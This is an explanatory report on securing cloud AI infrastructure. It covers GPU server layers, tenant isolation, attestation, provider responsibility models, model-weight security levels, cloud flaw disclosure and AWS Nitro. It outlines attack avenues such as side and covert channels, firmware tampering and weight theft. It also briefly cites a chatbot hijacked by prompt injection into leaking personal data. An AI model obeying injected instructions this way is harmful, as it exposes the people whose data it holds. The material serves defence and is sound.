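# Securing AI computing infrastructure: hardware, cloud platforms and the division of responsibility

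## What an AI cloud is made of and who could attack it

An AI cloud is a business that owns servers built for machine learning and rents them out over the internet. The expensive part of such a server is its accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of AI models, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Hyperscalers are the largest general-purpose cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and they rent out accelerators alongside storage, databases and many other services. Neoclouds mainly rent out GPUs. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) counted four large neoclouds and a couple of dozen small ones. Among the large ones, CoreWeave was far ahead of Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda Labs.

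A customer whose workload runs on a provider's equipment is a tenant, often one of many. The tenant usually has a contract only with the provider, but its security also depends on other companies: NVIDIA for the GPUs, Intel or AMD for the processors, a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, and the companies that write the software inside each component. Providers publish a shared responsibility model, which states which security duties are theirs and which are the customer's, but it does not let the customer inspect the machine. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US standards institute NIST, describes a loss of visibility and control as a consequence of moving to the cloud.

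An insurance company might want a language model to draft replies to claims. It downloads an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers produced by training) anyone may copy. It then rents an eight-GPU server for a week to fine-tune the model, or continue its training, on 200,000 old claim letters. The downloaded weights are public, but the insurer must keep the letters secret because they contain medical and financial details. It must also keep the fine-tuned weights secret, since they may reproduce passages from the letters. The insurer also needs to know that nobody else has altered the model at any stage.

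### The layers, from the chip up

Its server might be a DGX B300, for which NVIDIA lists eight GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, two Intel processors and 2 TB of ordinary memory. The letters start as text in ordinary memory. Once training begins, the weights and the current batch of letters are in GPU memory, where anyone who controls the chip can read both. An attacker needs less control than that to damage the model. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers flipped one bit in GPU memory and cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

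Every chip and card in the server carries firmware, low-level software that runs before or beneath the operating system. Firmware is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power, as NIST explains, so it survives a reboot and a change of tenant. An attacker who controls the motherboard's firmware controls which operating system starts, and therefore everything that system later touches. Bartock and colleagues give the example of LoJax, malware discovered in 2018 that lived in start-up firmware, survived reinstallation of the operating system and evaded standard virus scans. Bad firmware can also break the machine, perhaps permanently, as NIST warns.

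The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that lets operators manage the server remotely. It has its own network port and, according to CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, works even when the server is shut down. On the DGX B300, the BMC provides a remote keyboard, screen and mouse, and it is the only part of the machine still available if fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work. NSA (2023) warns that an intruder in the BMC can switch off start-up checks and alter data on attached drives. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits in commonly used BMC firmware. It also describes a route from the BMC to a command line on the server itself that requires no user's password and would put customer data within an intruder's reach.

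A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system. The DGX B300 has two, on its storage and management networks, so the letters pass through a DPU on their way in. Providers often put the rules that keep tenants' traffic apart on this card. Whoever controls it can remove those rules and read or change any traffic that the tenant has not encrypted. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) point out in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that the card stores its own software, so any changes the last tenant made to it remain after the provider wipes the server's disk. Some servers have no DPU. Patel and Nishball advised neoclouds in 2024 to leave it out to save money.

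Above the hardware, many providers run a hypervisor, software that divides one physical server into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Control of the hypervisor ordinarily gives access to the memory of every virtual machine on the server. The alternative is bare metal, where the tenant rents the whole physical server with no provider hypervisor between tenant and hardware. Nanos and colleagues note that frontier AI labs use bare metal and generally give the operator only read access to their systems. On bare metal, the insurer doesn't have to trust a provider's hypervisor, but it still has to trust the firmware, BMC and DPU. It also gets administrator rights on the machine, as the previous tenant did and the next one will.

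The insurer's own operating system then loads the GPU driver, which passes work and memory addresses to the GPUs. The driver runs with the full privileges of the kernel, the core of the operating system, so an attacker who compromises the driver can reach GPU memory and everything else on that system.

The training program usually arrives as a container, a packaged program that the operating system isolates from others, although they all share its kernel. NVIDIA supplies a toolkit that connects containers to the GPUs. A malicious software library inside the insurer's container can read the letters and weights without escaping it, because the training program has to read them too. If the library also exploits a flaw in the toolkit or the kernel, it can reach the rest of the server.

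The control plane is the systems that create, schedule and manage workloads across many servers. An attacker who controls it can start programs on the insurer's server or attach the server's storage to another machine. Patel and Nishball estimated that 70% of neocloud users wanted to use a scheduler called Slurm for this work, and 20% wanted Kubernetes. The same article describes the networks that connect a cluster: a front-end network for the internet and storage, a back-end network over which GPUs in different servers exchange results, and a management network for the BMCs. The insurer has only one server, so it does not need the back-end network, but the server still comes with eight cards for it.

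After the week of training, the insurer may keep the server and let its claims staff query the model. Model-serving software then receives their prompts and returns the answers, and someone who controls it can read the prompts and rewrite the answers. The software also caches intermediate results so that the GPU need not reprocess a long conversation for each new word. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) puts this cache at tens of gigabytes per session for long conversations and documents, and warns that sharing it between tenants can leak prompts.

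### How much tenants share

The insurer asked for a whole server. It could have asked for more or less separation from other customers, and at each lower level of separation it would share something else with them.

| What the tenant rents | What it shares with other tenants | What keeps them apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated cluster | The building, the provider's staff and often its management tools | Separate servers and networks |
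| Dedicated server | Also networks, storage systems and often the control plane | Network partitions, storage permissions |
| Virtual machine | Also the server's processors, memory, firmware and BMC | The hypervisor |
| Container | Also the operating system's kernel and the GPU driver | The kernel |
| Partition of one GPU | Also the GPU chip | The GPU's own hardware, or only its driver |

The arrangement in the second row was the norm for large training servers in 2024. Patel and Nishball wrote that a customer typically rents each GPU server as a whole unit, and that dividing it further is not worth the effort. There is more reason to divide GPUs used for serving models, because a small model leaves most of a large GPU idle. Noor and colleagues report that giving whole GPUs to single services wastes either computing capacity or memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into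 hardware partitions, but researchers have found that circuits common to all the partitions can carry information between them. Nanos and colleagues worry most about containers. They consider it bad design to rely on containers alone on shared hardware, and call virtual machines "less serious than containers, but still risky".

Sharing hardware can leak information even when every permission is correct. In a side channel, an observer infers another party's data or activity from an unintended effect, such as timing. Another customer on the insurer's server might notice that its own memory accesses slow down at regular intervals and infer when each training step begins. In a covert channel, two programs cooperate to pass information through such an effect. If the malicious library from earlier cannot reach the internet, it could make the GPU alternately busy and idle, and a program in the other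 customer's account could read the pattern as ones and zeros.

Ordinary cloud computing has all of these problems too, but AI makes them worse in two ways. First, a single server's memory can hold a very expensive model. A model with 500 billion weights at one byte each takes up 500 GB, less than a quarter of the GPU memory in one DGX B300. For a leading lab, those 500 GB can be the product of a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies them gets the model without repeating the run. Second, the hardware is scarce, so even a "dedicated" server can soon pass to another customer. *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute*, an investor's paper (Wiesbach and Vickery, 2026), describes demand exceeding supply by so much that even the hyperscalers ran short. Patel and Nishball priced an eight-GPU server of the 2024 generation at about $270,000. A provider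 loses money for every hour such a machine spends being thoroughly cleaned between tenants, and Nanos and colleagues found providers that recycled machines instead of setting them up from scratch.

### How a tenant can check what a machine has loaded

If a stranger had administrator rights on the insurer's server last week, the insurer would want evidence that the firmware is still the manufacturer's. It cannot rely on the server's own report, because altered firmware could produce a false one.

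The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short, fixed-length number called a digest. The common SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit digest whether the file is one byte or many gigabytes, as IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains, and changing one bit of the input changes the digest completely. For example, the words "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit in a computer's memory, but their SHA-256 digests begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. NIST also requires that it be infeasible to find two different inputs with the same digest. So if last week's tenant changed one byte in a firmware file of 32 million bytes, perhaps the byte that turns on a security check, the new digest will not match the old one, though the mismatch does not show which byte changed or why.

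The insurer still needs to know the right digest, and it can verify this with a digital signature. The firmware's maker creates the signature from the digest using a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature belongs to exactly this file. After the one-byte change, the signature no longer matches, and the attacker cannot produce a new one without the private key.

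An attacker could also have altered the program that does this checking, and a second program added to check the first could have been altered too. The checks therefore have to start from a root of trust, a component that everyone assumes is correct. This is often a small amount of code in read-only memory. Bartock and colleagues note that code nobody can change also can't be patched, so designers try to keep it as small as possible.

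From the root, the machine can start up by measured boot, in which each stage records the hash of the next before running it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, give a short version: code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel. A security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM) can store the results. Software cannot write whatever it likes into the chip's boot registers. It can only extend them:

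new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the hash of the next stage)

The one changed byte alters the firmware's hash, and with it every value of the register from then until the next restart. Malicious firmware that has gained control by then can add further entries, but it cannot feasibly restore the expected value. Measured boot only keeps a record and blocks nothing, so many servers also use secure boot, which blocks code without a valid signature. The record can still reveal an old firmware version with a known vulnerability, which has a valid signature but a different hash from the current version. Some systems also derive secret keys from these measurements.

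Attestation lets a distant party use the record. The hardware signs a statement of what it is and what software it has loaded. The insurer uploads its letters in encrypted form and keeps the key on its own computer. That computer sends the rented server a fresh random number, so that an old statement cannot be reused. The server's security chip signs the number together with its register values. A verifier, which may be the insurer or a service it relies on, compares the values with those of known good software, and the insurer's computer releases the key only if they match. If the altered byte is present, they don't match, and the server cannot decrypt the letters. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same procedure for a company that wants to release a machine-learning model, or the key to one, only to a machine in good condition. This kind of attestation covers what the server loaded at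 start-up, so it cannot rule out a flaw in the genuine software that someone exploits later.

Even on a clean machine, the letters have to be readable while the GPUs work on them. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data in use, so that the provider's own software can't read it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the tenant uses attestation to check that the TEE is real before sending anything in. NVIDIA sells a version for GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that it requires no change to existing applications but is proprietary, highly complex and hard for outsiders to inspect.

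### Four places an attacker can stand

What an attacker can do to the insurer depends mostly on where the attacker stands.

An attacker could be another tenant of the same cloud provider. *Cascade* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI systems built from several components, describes an attacker who runs their own workloads on the same physical hardware as the victim but has neither administrator rights nor physical access. Such an attacker can still try side channels, or disturb memory to flip bits in the victim's data.

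The provider and its staff control the hypervisor, the BMCs and the control plane as part of their job. An outsider who steals an employee's password gets the same access as that employee. Someone in the supply chain can tamper with a chip, a firmware update or an open-source library before the server or its software arrives. Someone with physical access, such as a repair technician or a burglar, can pull out a drive or attach a probe to the memory. These groups may overlap, since the provider's own technicians are staff who also have physical access.

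Most defences work against only some of these attackers. If the insurer moves from a virtual machine to a dedicated server, other customers can no longer spy on it through a side channel on that server, but the move does not hinder a dishonest administrator with access to the BMC. Encrypting the drives protects the data on a stolen drive, provided that the key is not in the same building. It does not stop an intruder in the running system, because the system decrypts every file the training program opens. Some makers ship servers that will not start without a secret known only to maker and customer, which guards against tampering in transit. An attacker who works for the maker and can use its signing key can still install malicious firmware before the server ships, with a valid signature and a digest that matches the one the maker published.

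Confidential computing is the main defence against the administrator, but it does not stop the malicious library in the insurer's container, which runs inside the protected area with the letters because the insurer put it there. Research on these systems also leaves out some attackers. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a confidential AI system built on protected processors and GPUs, assumes an attacker who controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the network, has full administrator rights over Kubernetes and can probe the memory. It excludes side channels, although the underlying platform includes some protection against them. It also excludes denial of service, since whoever runs the infrastructure can always switch it off. *Cascade* assumes nearly the opposite attacker, who can use side channels and disturb memory but has no administrator rights and cannot use physical probes.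 A system that defends against every attack in *EnclaveX*'s threat model could therefore still leak the insurer's letters through a side channel to another tenant on the same machine.

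## How cloud contracts divide security duties

For every duty in a provider's shared responsibility model, the insurer should ask whether the document states who has the duty, whether that party can carry it out, and whether the other party can check. Guarding the building meets all three conditions fairly well, because providers state that they do it, they control the doors, and an outside auditor can inspect the locks. Patching the hypervisor is harder for the tenant to check, because a tenant normally can't see which version it is running on.

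### What four providers publish

The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, assigns security "of" the cloud to AWS and security "in" the cloud to the customer. AWS runs everything "from the host operating system and virtualization layer down" to the building. A customer with a virtual machine manages the operating system inside it (including security patches), any software the customer installs, and the firewall settings.

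AWS does not mention GPUs when dividing security duties, but its general wording settles most of the division for virtual machines. GPU firmware is part of the infrastructure, so AWS is responsible for it. The GPU driver runs inside the customer's operating system, so the customer has to patch it. Bare metal is less clear because AWS divides duties between the host and guest operating systems, and a bare-metal server has only one operating system, which the customer controls.

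Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* says customers are always responsible for their data, endpoints (such as staff laptops), accounts and access management. For AI, Microsoft takes responsibility for "the AI infrastructure, model hosting, and platform-level safeguards". Customers are responsible for how they use AI, including defending against prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains instructions that hijack it.

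Microsoft's separate version for AI divides an AI application into platform, application and usage layers. Security duties "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks". The platform layer includes the infrastructure that runs the model, but the security advice for that layer is about filtering harmful prompts and answers, and neither page mentions GPUs. A Microsoft e-book gives a clearer division for customers who build models on rented infrastructure. Microsoft provides the infrastructure, and the customer secures its own models, data and applications. Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products such as Copilot. It recommends building custom models, which is close to the insurer's plan, only for customers with deep expertise in data science and security.

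Google Cloud argues that the shared responsibility model "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security ...", since most cloud breaches come from misconfiguration and customers struggle to keep up with changing products. Its alternative, "shared fate", adds secure default configurations, closer help from Google and access to cyber-insurance through Munich Re and Allianz. Google is still responsible for the underlying network and infrastructure, and customers for their data and access policies. Google also concedes that duties during an incident "aren't easily defined".

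For its managed Kubernetes service, Google Cloud lists hardware, firmware, the kernel and the operating system among the things it protects. None of the other three providers names firmware in its responsibility documents. Google Cloud's list does not mention GPUs. According to its set-up guide *Run GPUs in GKE Standard node pools*, Google installs the GPU driver automatically if the customer selects that option in the command that creates the machines. Otherwise, the customer has to install it.

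CoreWeave, a neocloud, is more explicit about GPUs and publishes a table of 16 layers that names GPUs, network cards and drivers. It promises "a healthy, validated Node with working GPUs" (a node is one server in a cluster), and the customer manages whatever it runs on top. CoreWeave supplies the operating system and the GPU driver, while the customer chooses the driver version and decides when to install a new system image. The formal version, CoreWeave's *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?*, makes clients responsible for everything within their "absolute control". That phrase leaves unclear who is responsible for things both sides partly control, such as the driver version.

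CoreWeave's table has no row for firmware. It presumably belongs with server hardware, which CoreWeave manages and monitors for faults. But a GPU with malicious firmware may work normally, so monitoring for faults does not show that the firmware is genuine.

In *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, AJ, a field security chief at Oracle, makes the provider responsible for securing the physical GPUs, the virtualization layer and the fast network. A customer who deploys its own model is responsible for securing the weights. AJ presents this division as a practical lens, not a formal standard, and it does not cover GPU firmware or drivers.

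### The duties, layer by layer

The insurer could buy computing power in four ways. It could rent a bare-metal server and install its own operating system, or rent a virtual machine. It could use managed training, where the provider also runs the operating system and the scheduler. Or it could send prompts to an inference API, an internet service through which a provider runs a model for its customers.

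The table combines the documents above. Italics mark duties inferred from a broader term, such as "infrastructure" or "operating system", because no document names the component for that kind of service. The container runtime is the program that starts containers and sets up their isolation.

| Layer | Bare metal | Virtual machine | Managed training | Inference API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
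| Facility | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Server and GPU firmware | *Provider* | *Provider* | Provider for servers, *provider* for GPUs | *Provider* |
| GPU driver | *Customer* | *Customer* | Usually provider, with some choices left to the customer | *Provider* |
| Hypervisor | None | Provider | *Provider, if there is one* | *Provider, if there is one* |
| Container runtime | *Customer* | *Customer* | Provider | *Provider* |
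| Network separation | Provider between tenants, customer for its own firewall | Provider between tenants, customer for its own firewall | Provider between tenants, customer for its own network rules | *Provider* |
| Identities and keys | Provider runs the login system, customer manages accounts and keys | Provider runs the login system, customer manages accounts and keys | Provider runs the login system, customer manages accounts and keys | Customer for its accounts and API keys |
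| Model weights | Customer | Customer | Customer | Provider |

As the insurer moves right, from bare metal towards an inference API, it hands more work to the provider and sees less of how the provider does it. On bare metal, the insurer installs the GPU driver itself and can check the version at any time. Behind an inference API, it may not know whose data center the model runs in. The API company may rent its GPUs from another provider, and a break-in can then spread from one company to the next, as in the Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026.

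The same hardware can also come with different security duties. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparison of GPU clouds, describes CoreWeave as renting out whole servers as bare metal. Nebius and Crusoe also rent out whole servers but run a virtual machine on each, partly because virtual machines start faster and are easier to isolate on the network. An insurer that moved from CoreWeave to Nebius would still have eight GPUs to itself, but its server would also run a hypervisor that someone else must patch.

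A shared duty can go wrong even when both parties do what they promised, as the GPU driver under managed training shows. Suppose the insurer uses CoreWeave's managed service and NVIDIA fixes a serious driver flaw halfway through the week. CoreWeave publishes the fixed version, but that does not update the insurer's servers. According to CoreWeave, the insurer can choose a setting that starts new servers with the update. Servers already running need a further step from the customer. With three days of training left, the insurer has a good reason to delay that step, even though CoreWeave warns customers about conditions in which "the exploitation window is one hour". CoreWeave steps in only when a version reaches the end of its supported life. The insurer can at least check its driver version and act on it, if someone there knows that the insurer is responsible for doing so.

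Firmware protection is harder for the insurer to check. On the managed Kubernetes service, Google states that it protects the firmware, which it can do because it owns the servers and controls the updates. Although the duty is clearly assigned, the insurer has to trust that Google performs it, since the insurer has no independent way to read the firmware beneath its containers.

Providers usually offer an audit instead. CoreWeave has a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. It also gives customers the results of outside penetration tests. An auditor might find that staff have a procedure for restoring firmware and followed it in the sampled cases. That is useful evidence about the company, but weak evidence about the particular server the insurer received on Monday. Attestation could provide evidence about that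 server, if its hardware supports it.

The insurer is in a worse position on bare metal, because the previous tenant had administrator rights and these documents from the four providers don't mention restoring firmware between tenants. If the flaw is in NVIDIA's own GPU firmware, the provider needs a fix that only NVIDIA can write, and the documents give NVIDIA no duties.

As with firmware, the insurer relies on the provider for network separation, which CoreWeave enforces with DPUs on its servers. The insurer can test its own firewall, but it can't easily tell whether another customer could reach its storage or management network. Providers can misconfigure this separation without any tenant noticing, which is one reason SemiAnalysis audited 25 GPU clouds in 2026.

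The party that a cloud contract makes responsible for model weights often can't fix the flaws that expose them. A customer using a virtual machine is responsible for its weights but can do little about a hypervisor flaw that exposes the machine's memory. The customer can encrypt the weights in storage, restrict its own staff's access and delete copies, but encryption in storage doesn't protect the weights during training.

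Customers can do the most for themselves by controlling their encryption keys. CoreWeave lets customers supply their own keys for its object storage, and planned a limited release in late 2026 of a system in which the main key never leaves the customer's own vault. If the insurer revokes access in its vault, CoreWeave's next attempt to obtain a working key fails. The insurer doesn't have to rely on CoreWeave's assurance, because the revocation happens on the insurer's own equipment. Revoking access can't recover letters that someone has already copied from a running server.

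### Attempts at a common scheme

Every provider has its own table of security duties, so two industry groups have tried to write one for everybody. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, publishes a catalogue of security controls called the AI Controls Matrix. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the current version, which has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. It records who is responsible for each objective, with roles that include the cloud provider, the model provider and the AI customer. One domain has 13 controls for models, including the protection of weights.

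Companies can submit a 320-question self-assessment to the Alliance's registry, or go further and get certified by an outside auditor. The matrix therefore provides stronger checks than the providers' own documents, although audits still have the limits described above.

Bregkou finds that 85 of the matrix's 247 objectives have no counterpart in the EU's AI Act and 110 have none in NIST's AI risk documents, and explains that those texts leave infrastructure security to other standards. But the matrix's own infrastructure domain has the same controls as the Alliance's older matrix for ordinary cloud computing, so in that domain a GPU cloud faces the same requirements as a company that hosts websites.

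The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, starts from the idea that each component should have exactly one accountable party. It has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. CoSAI's governing board approved the framework on 26 May, and CoSAI noted that AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI by that date.

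CoSAI's main example is a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. CoSAI divides responsibility for the leak among four parties, which improves on the usual argument in which each blames the next. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection, the application developer for letting the chatbot reach the data, the cloud provider for containing the damage, and the company that deployed the chatbot for classifying the data properly.

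CoSAI's framework is much less detailed below the software layers. "AI Compute Infrastructure" is a single row, for which the platform provider is accountable and the customer is "Not Involved". That row has to cover everything from the GPU's firmware to the hypervisor. The summary table also conflicts with the principle of one accountable party. For rented infrastructure, it marks the platform layer as both "Customer-owned" and "Provider-managed", which under CoSAI's definitions makes the customer fully accountable for a layer that the provider owns and operates. An appendix resolves this by assigning the operating system and model-serving software to the customer, and the computing, storage and network equipment to the provider.

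CoSAI requires evidence for every responsibility it assigns. It expects a cloud provider to supply at least a SOC 2 Type II report, a summary of penetration tests and commitments on incident response. It classes the SOC 2 report as "attestation", meaning a third party's compliance statement. The term can also mean a statement signed by hardware, so a buyer who asks for "attestation" should specify which one. The framework leaves penalties to law and contracts. Neither CoSAI nor the Alliance gives chip makers a role of their own.

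### Security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, proposed a common scale for how much protection an AI lab's very valuable models need. It drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. The report concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a lab's other secrets. Weights take up terabytes, so a large unauthorised copy is easier to notice, and most work with a model does not require reading the complete file. A model's architecture is harder to guard because an engineer can memorise it and take it out of the lab.

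Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. The report defines five security levels by the attacker a lab could probably withstand:

1. amateurs
2. professional criminals making a moderate or untargeted effort
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by leading state agencies
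5. top-priority operations by the most capable states

The insurer would care mainly about the first three. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and that a few were perhaps starting on level 4. The speaker stressed that labs do not publish this information. The estimate is also undated, so it is only a rough indication of where labs stand now.

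RAND limited its 2024 report to measures that AI organisations could take themselves, which are not enough for level 5, the top security level. A task force of engineers, with input from labs, data-centre operators and former officials, has since drafted a standard for that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft, version 0.1, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so that labs could reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

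Several of these measures can come only from the chip maker:

- a root of trust inside the accelerator, with its own identity and key storage
- memory protection that the accelerator controls itself, even if the rest of the server is under an attacker's control
- encryption of the links between accelerators
- protection against physical tampering with the chip and its memory
- a check that the accelerator runs only authorised code

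Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in current products. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. The draft urges labs to approach chip makers while a new chip is still being designed, because they can't influence the design afterwards. This might work for a lab that buys tens of thousands of GPUs, but not for an insurer that rents eight for a week.

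The draft describes one partial solution that does not depend on the chip makers. A lab could restrict its accelerators to a few large, pre-checked programs that cannot leak data even in combination. This would take more engineering work but would not require a new chip.

The data-centre operator has to provide other measures, unless the lab builds its own facility. These include building to the US government's standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence, shielding the racks, and physically limiting how fast data can leave the area where the weights are. The speed limit is useful because it still works after other defences have failed. The 500 GB model from the previous section would take about 46 days to copy out at one megabit per second. But the limit also obstructs training spread across several sites, which the task force lists as an open problem.

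RAND has extended its own work in two reports. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the five-level scale to research ideas and concludes that levels 4 and 5 might require government help. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a facility with strict internal partitions and one-way data links, which, according to the report, operators could build today with proven technology. That sounds more hopeful than the level 5 draft, but the facility would only run finished models, with fixed software and limited connections, whereas a lab also has to train new ones.

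### When the flaw is on the provider's side

If someone finds a flaw in a provider's hypervisor, the provider has a duty to fix it but may have no duty to tell the insurer that the flaw existed.

There is a public system for tracking security flaws in ordinary software. A flaw receives an identifier called a CVE, and NIST adds details such as severity in its database. CISA keeps a shorter list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Security teams search these lists for products they own and install the updates.

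In *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026), Sara Ann Brackett argues that this system does not fit flaws inside a cloud service. Providers do not consistently disclose flaws they can fix without customers doing anything. A US review board recommended fuller disclosure after the 2023 break-in at Microsoft Exchange Online, but the government dissolved the board in early 2025. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws. Brackett objects that this covers only some flaws and that rating severity involves judgement, so providers largely decide which of their own flaws become public.

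A flaw without a CVE also can't appear on CISA's list, which had 1,551 entries in March 2026, so the agency loses its usual way of warning the public that attackers are using it. Other providers may not hear of the flaw either. Independently built cloud services can share a flaw because they use the same open-source component, yet nobody is responsible for checking the others when one turns out to be vulnerable. Providers pay outside researchers for reports, and Google's cloud programme paid about $3.6 million in a year, but each company runs its own scheme and doesn't have to publish the results. A volunteer database backed by the security company Wiz collects known cloud flaws, but providers don't have to contribute.

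Brackett thinks AI makes this more urgent, partly because newer GPU clouds may have less mature security teams. The Atlantic Council brief recommends that the White House's cyber office lead a public system for sharing data on cloud flaws, and that Congress revive the review board and give it the power to demand evidence.

There is a reasonable case for continuing to let cloud providers fix flaws without publishing a CVE. Customers mainly use CVEs to learn that they have something to install. If a provider replaces the faulty code on all its servers overnight, its customers have nothing to install, and they are safer than if thousands of them had to apply the patch themselves. On this view, a notice would only worry them. A public description could also help attackers target another provider that has not yet fixed the same component. And NIST was already struggling to keep up with submissions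 to its database, which rose by 32% in 2024, and its backlog was still growing in early 2025.

This is convincing only about the time after the repair. Suppose the hypervisor flaw let one tenant read another's memory from March until the provider fixed it in June, and the insurer trained its model on a virtual machine in April. The insurer has nothing to patch, but it needs to be told about the flaw so that it can replace any passwords and keys that were in memory, search its own logs for signs that someone used them, and ask its lawyers whether it must inform the people whose medical details were in the letters.

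Silent repair is not enough, because the provider can't always establish that nobody used the flaw. One tenant reading another's memory may leave no trace in any log, and the insurer couldn't verify the provider's conclusion anyway. The risk of helping attackers justifies delaying a notice until other providers have made the same repair, but not withholding it permanently. Under Microsoft's and Google's 2024 announcements, a customer of either company in the insurer's position could expect a CVE only if the company had rated the flaw critical.

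## Hardware roots of trust at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

A customer who rents a bare-metal server needs to know whether a previous tenant altered its firmware. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each install their own security hardware to prevent such tampering. It checks the server before any customer software starts, and the customer can't change the security hardware afterwards. The companies differ in how much of this hardware an outsider can inspect, and none has shown that it covers accelerators as thoroughly as ordinary processors.

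### AWS Nitro

Nitro underlies every type of server AWS has introduced on EC2, its server-rental service, since early 2018. The customer's workload runs on the main board, which has Intel, AMD or Amazon Graviton processors. Everything that communicates with the outside world runs on one or more Nitro Cards, which connect to the main board but have their own processors and firmware. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, AWS designs the chips and firmware itself.

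One card may handle the customer's private network, another the network storage volumes, and another the local drives. If the insurer keeps its letters on an encrypted volume, the storage card decrypts each block as the server reads it. The unencrypted key exists only in the card's own memory, so malware on the main board can't steal it, but the malware can read the letters once the card has decrypted them.

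The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the root of trust for the whole server and its only link to the control plane. When AWS starts or stops a virtual machine, the controller receives an encrypted request, checks that the sender is authorized, and logs the request. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that in normal operation, each part of Nitro waits for commands and returns results, and never opens an outbound connection. If code in the hypervisor tries to contact a card, the card rejects the attempt and raises an alarm.

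A separate Nitro Security Chip on the main board extends the controller's checks to the parts the customer uses. A start-up goes as follows:

1. The controller runs code from read-only memory, which measures and verifies the controller's next firmware.
2. A TPM releases the keys for the remaining software only if the measurements have not changed. If they have, AWS takes the server out of service.
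3. The security chip meanwhile holds the main processors and the BMC in reset, so they can't run anything. The controller checks the motherboard's start-up firmware, the BMC's firmware and all other system firmware.
4. The security chip releases the processors and the BMC, which start from the firmware that the controller has just checked.
5. If the customer rented a virtual machine, the controller supplies a known-good copy of the hypervisor on a read-only drive.

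While the server runs, the security chip intercepts every attempt to write to the motherboard's firmware storage. This matters most on bare metal, where the previous tenant may have had full administrator rights. Even with those rights, the tenant could not have replaced the firmware, because the main processors can't write to it.

The Nitro Hypervisor does much less than an ordinary hypervisor because the cards handle most of the usual tasks. It divides memory and processor time between virtual machines and assigns devices to them. It has no network software, no general file system and no command line. An attacker who broke into it could reach customers' memory, but would find few tools and no direct route to AWS's network. AWS can replace the whole hypervisor while customers' virtual machines keep running.

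AWS's best-known claim about Nitro is that "there is no mechanism for any system or person to log in" to the servers, or to read the memory of a customer's instance (AWS's term for a rented server or virtual machine). The claim covers AWS's own staff, who can do maintenance only through a fixed set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, adds that AWS has written these restrictions into its service terms, so a customer could treat a violation as a breach of contract.

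The claim covers only what employees can do with the system as AWS has built it, not what AWS might build next. AWS signs Nitro's firmware and can update it with almost no visible effect on customers. This lets AWS fix flaws quickly, but AWS could use the same process to install a version that has a way to log in. With Nitro, the insurer doesn't have to trust each technician, but it still has to trust AWS as a company.

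### What outside reviewers could examine

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security firm, to review Nitro in late 2022 and early 2023. In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French version of NCC's report, Redford and Kuan (2023) assessed seven claims, including the one about logging in, one that no administrative command can reach customer content, and one that servers run only tested and signed software.

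The reviewers concluded that the design fully supported all seven statements. They also described safeguards that AWS's summary leaves out, such as operator permissions that expire quickly and quotas on how many servers one operator can affect in a given period. An employee who abused the system could therefore cause about as much damage as a small hardware failure. One of the statements covers only encrypted storage volumes, and customers can still choose unencrypted ones.

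NCC worked mainly from interviews with Nitro engineers and documents that AWS supplied, and did no hands-on testing. The hypervisor, the cards, their firmware and the physical security of the data centres were outside the review's scope. Redford and Kuan say they cannot vouch that the finished system matches the design, and they give no assurance about later changes, including any that AWS might be forced to make.

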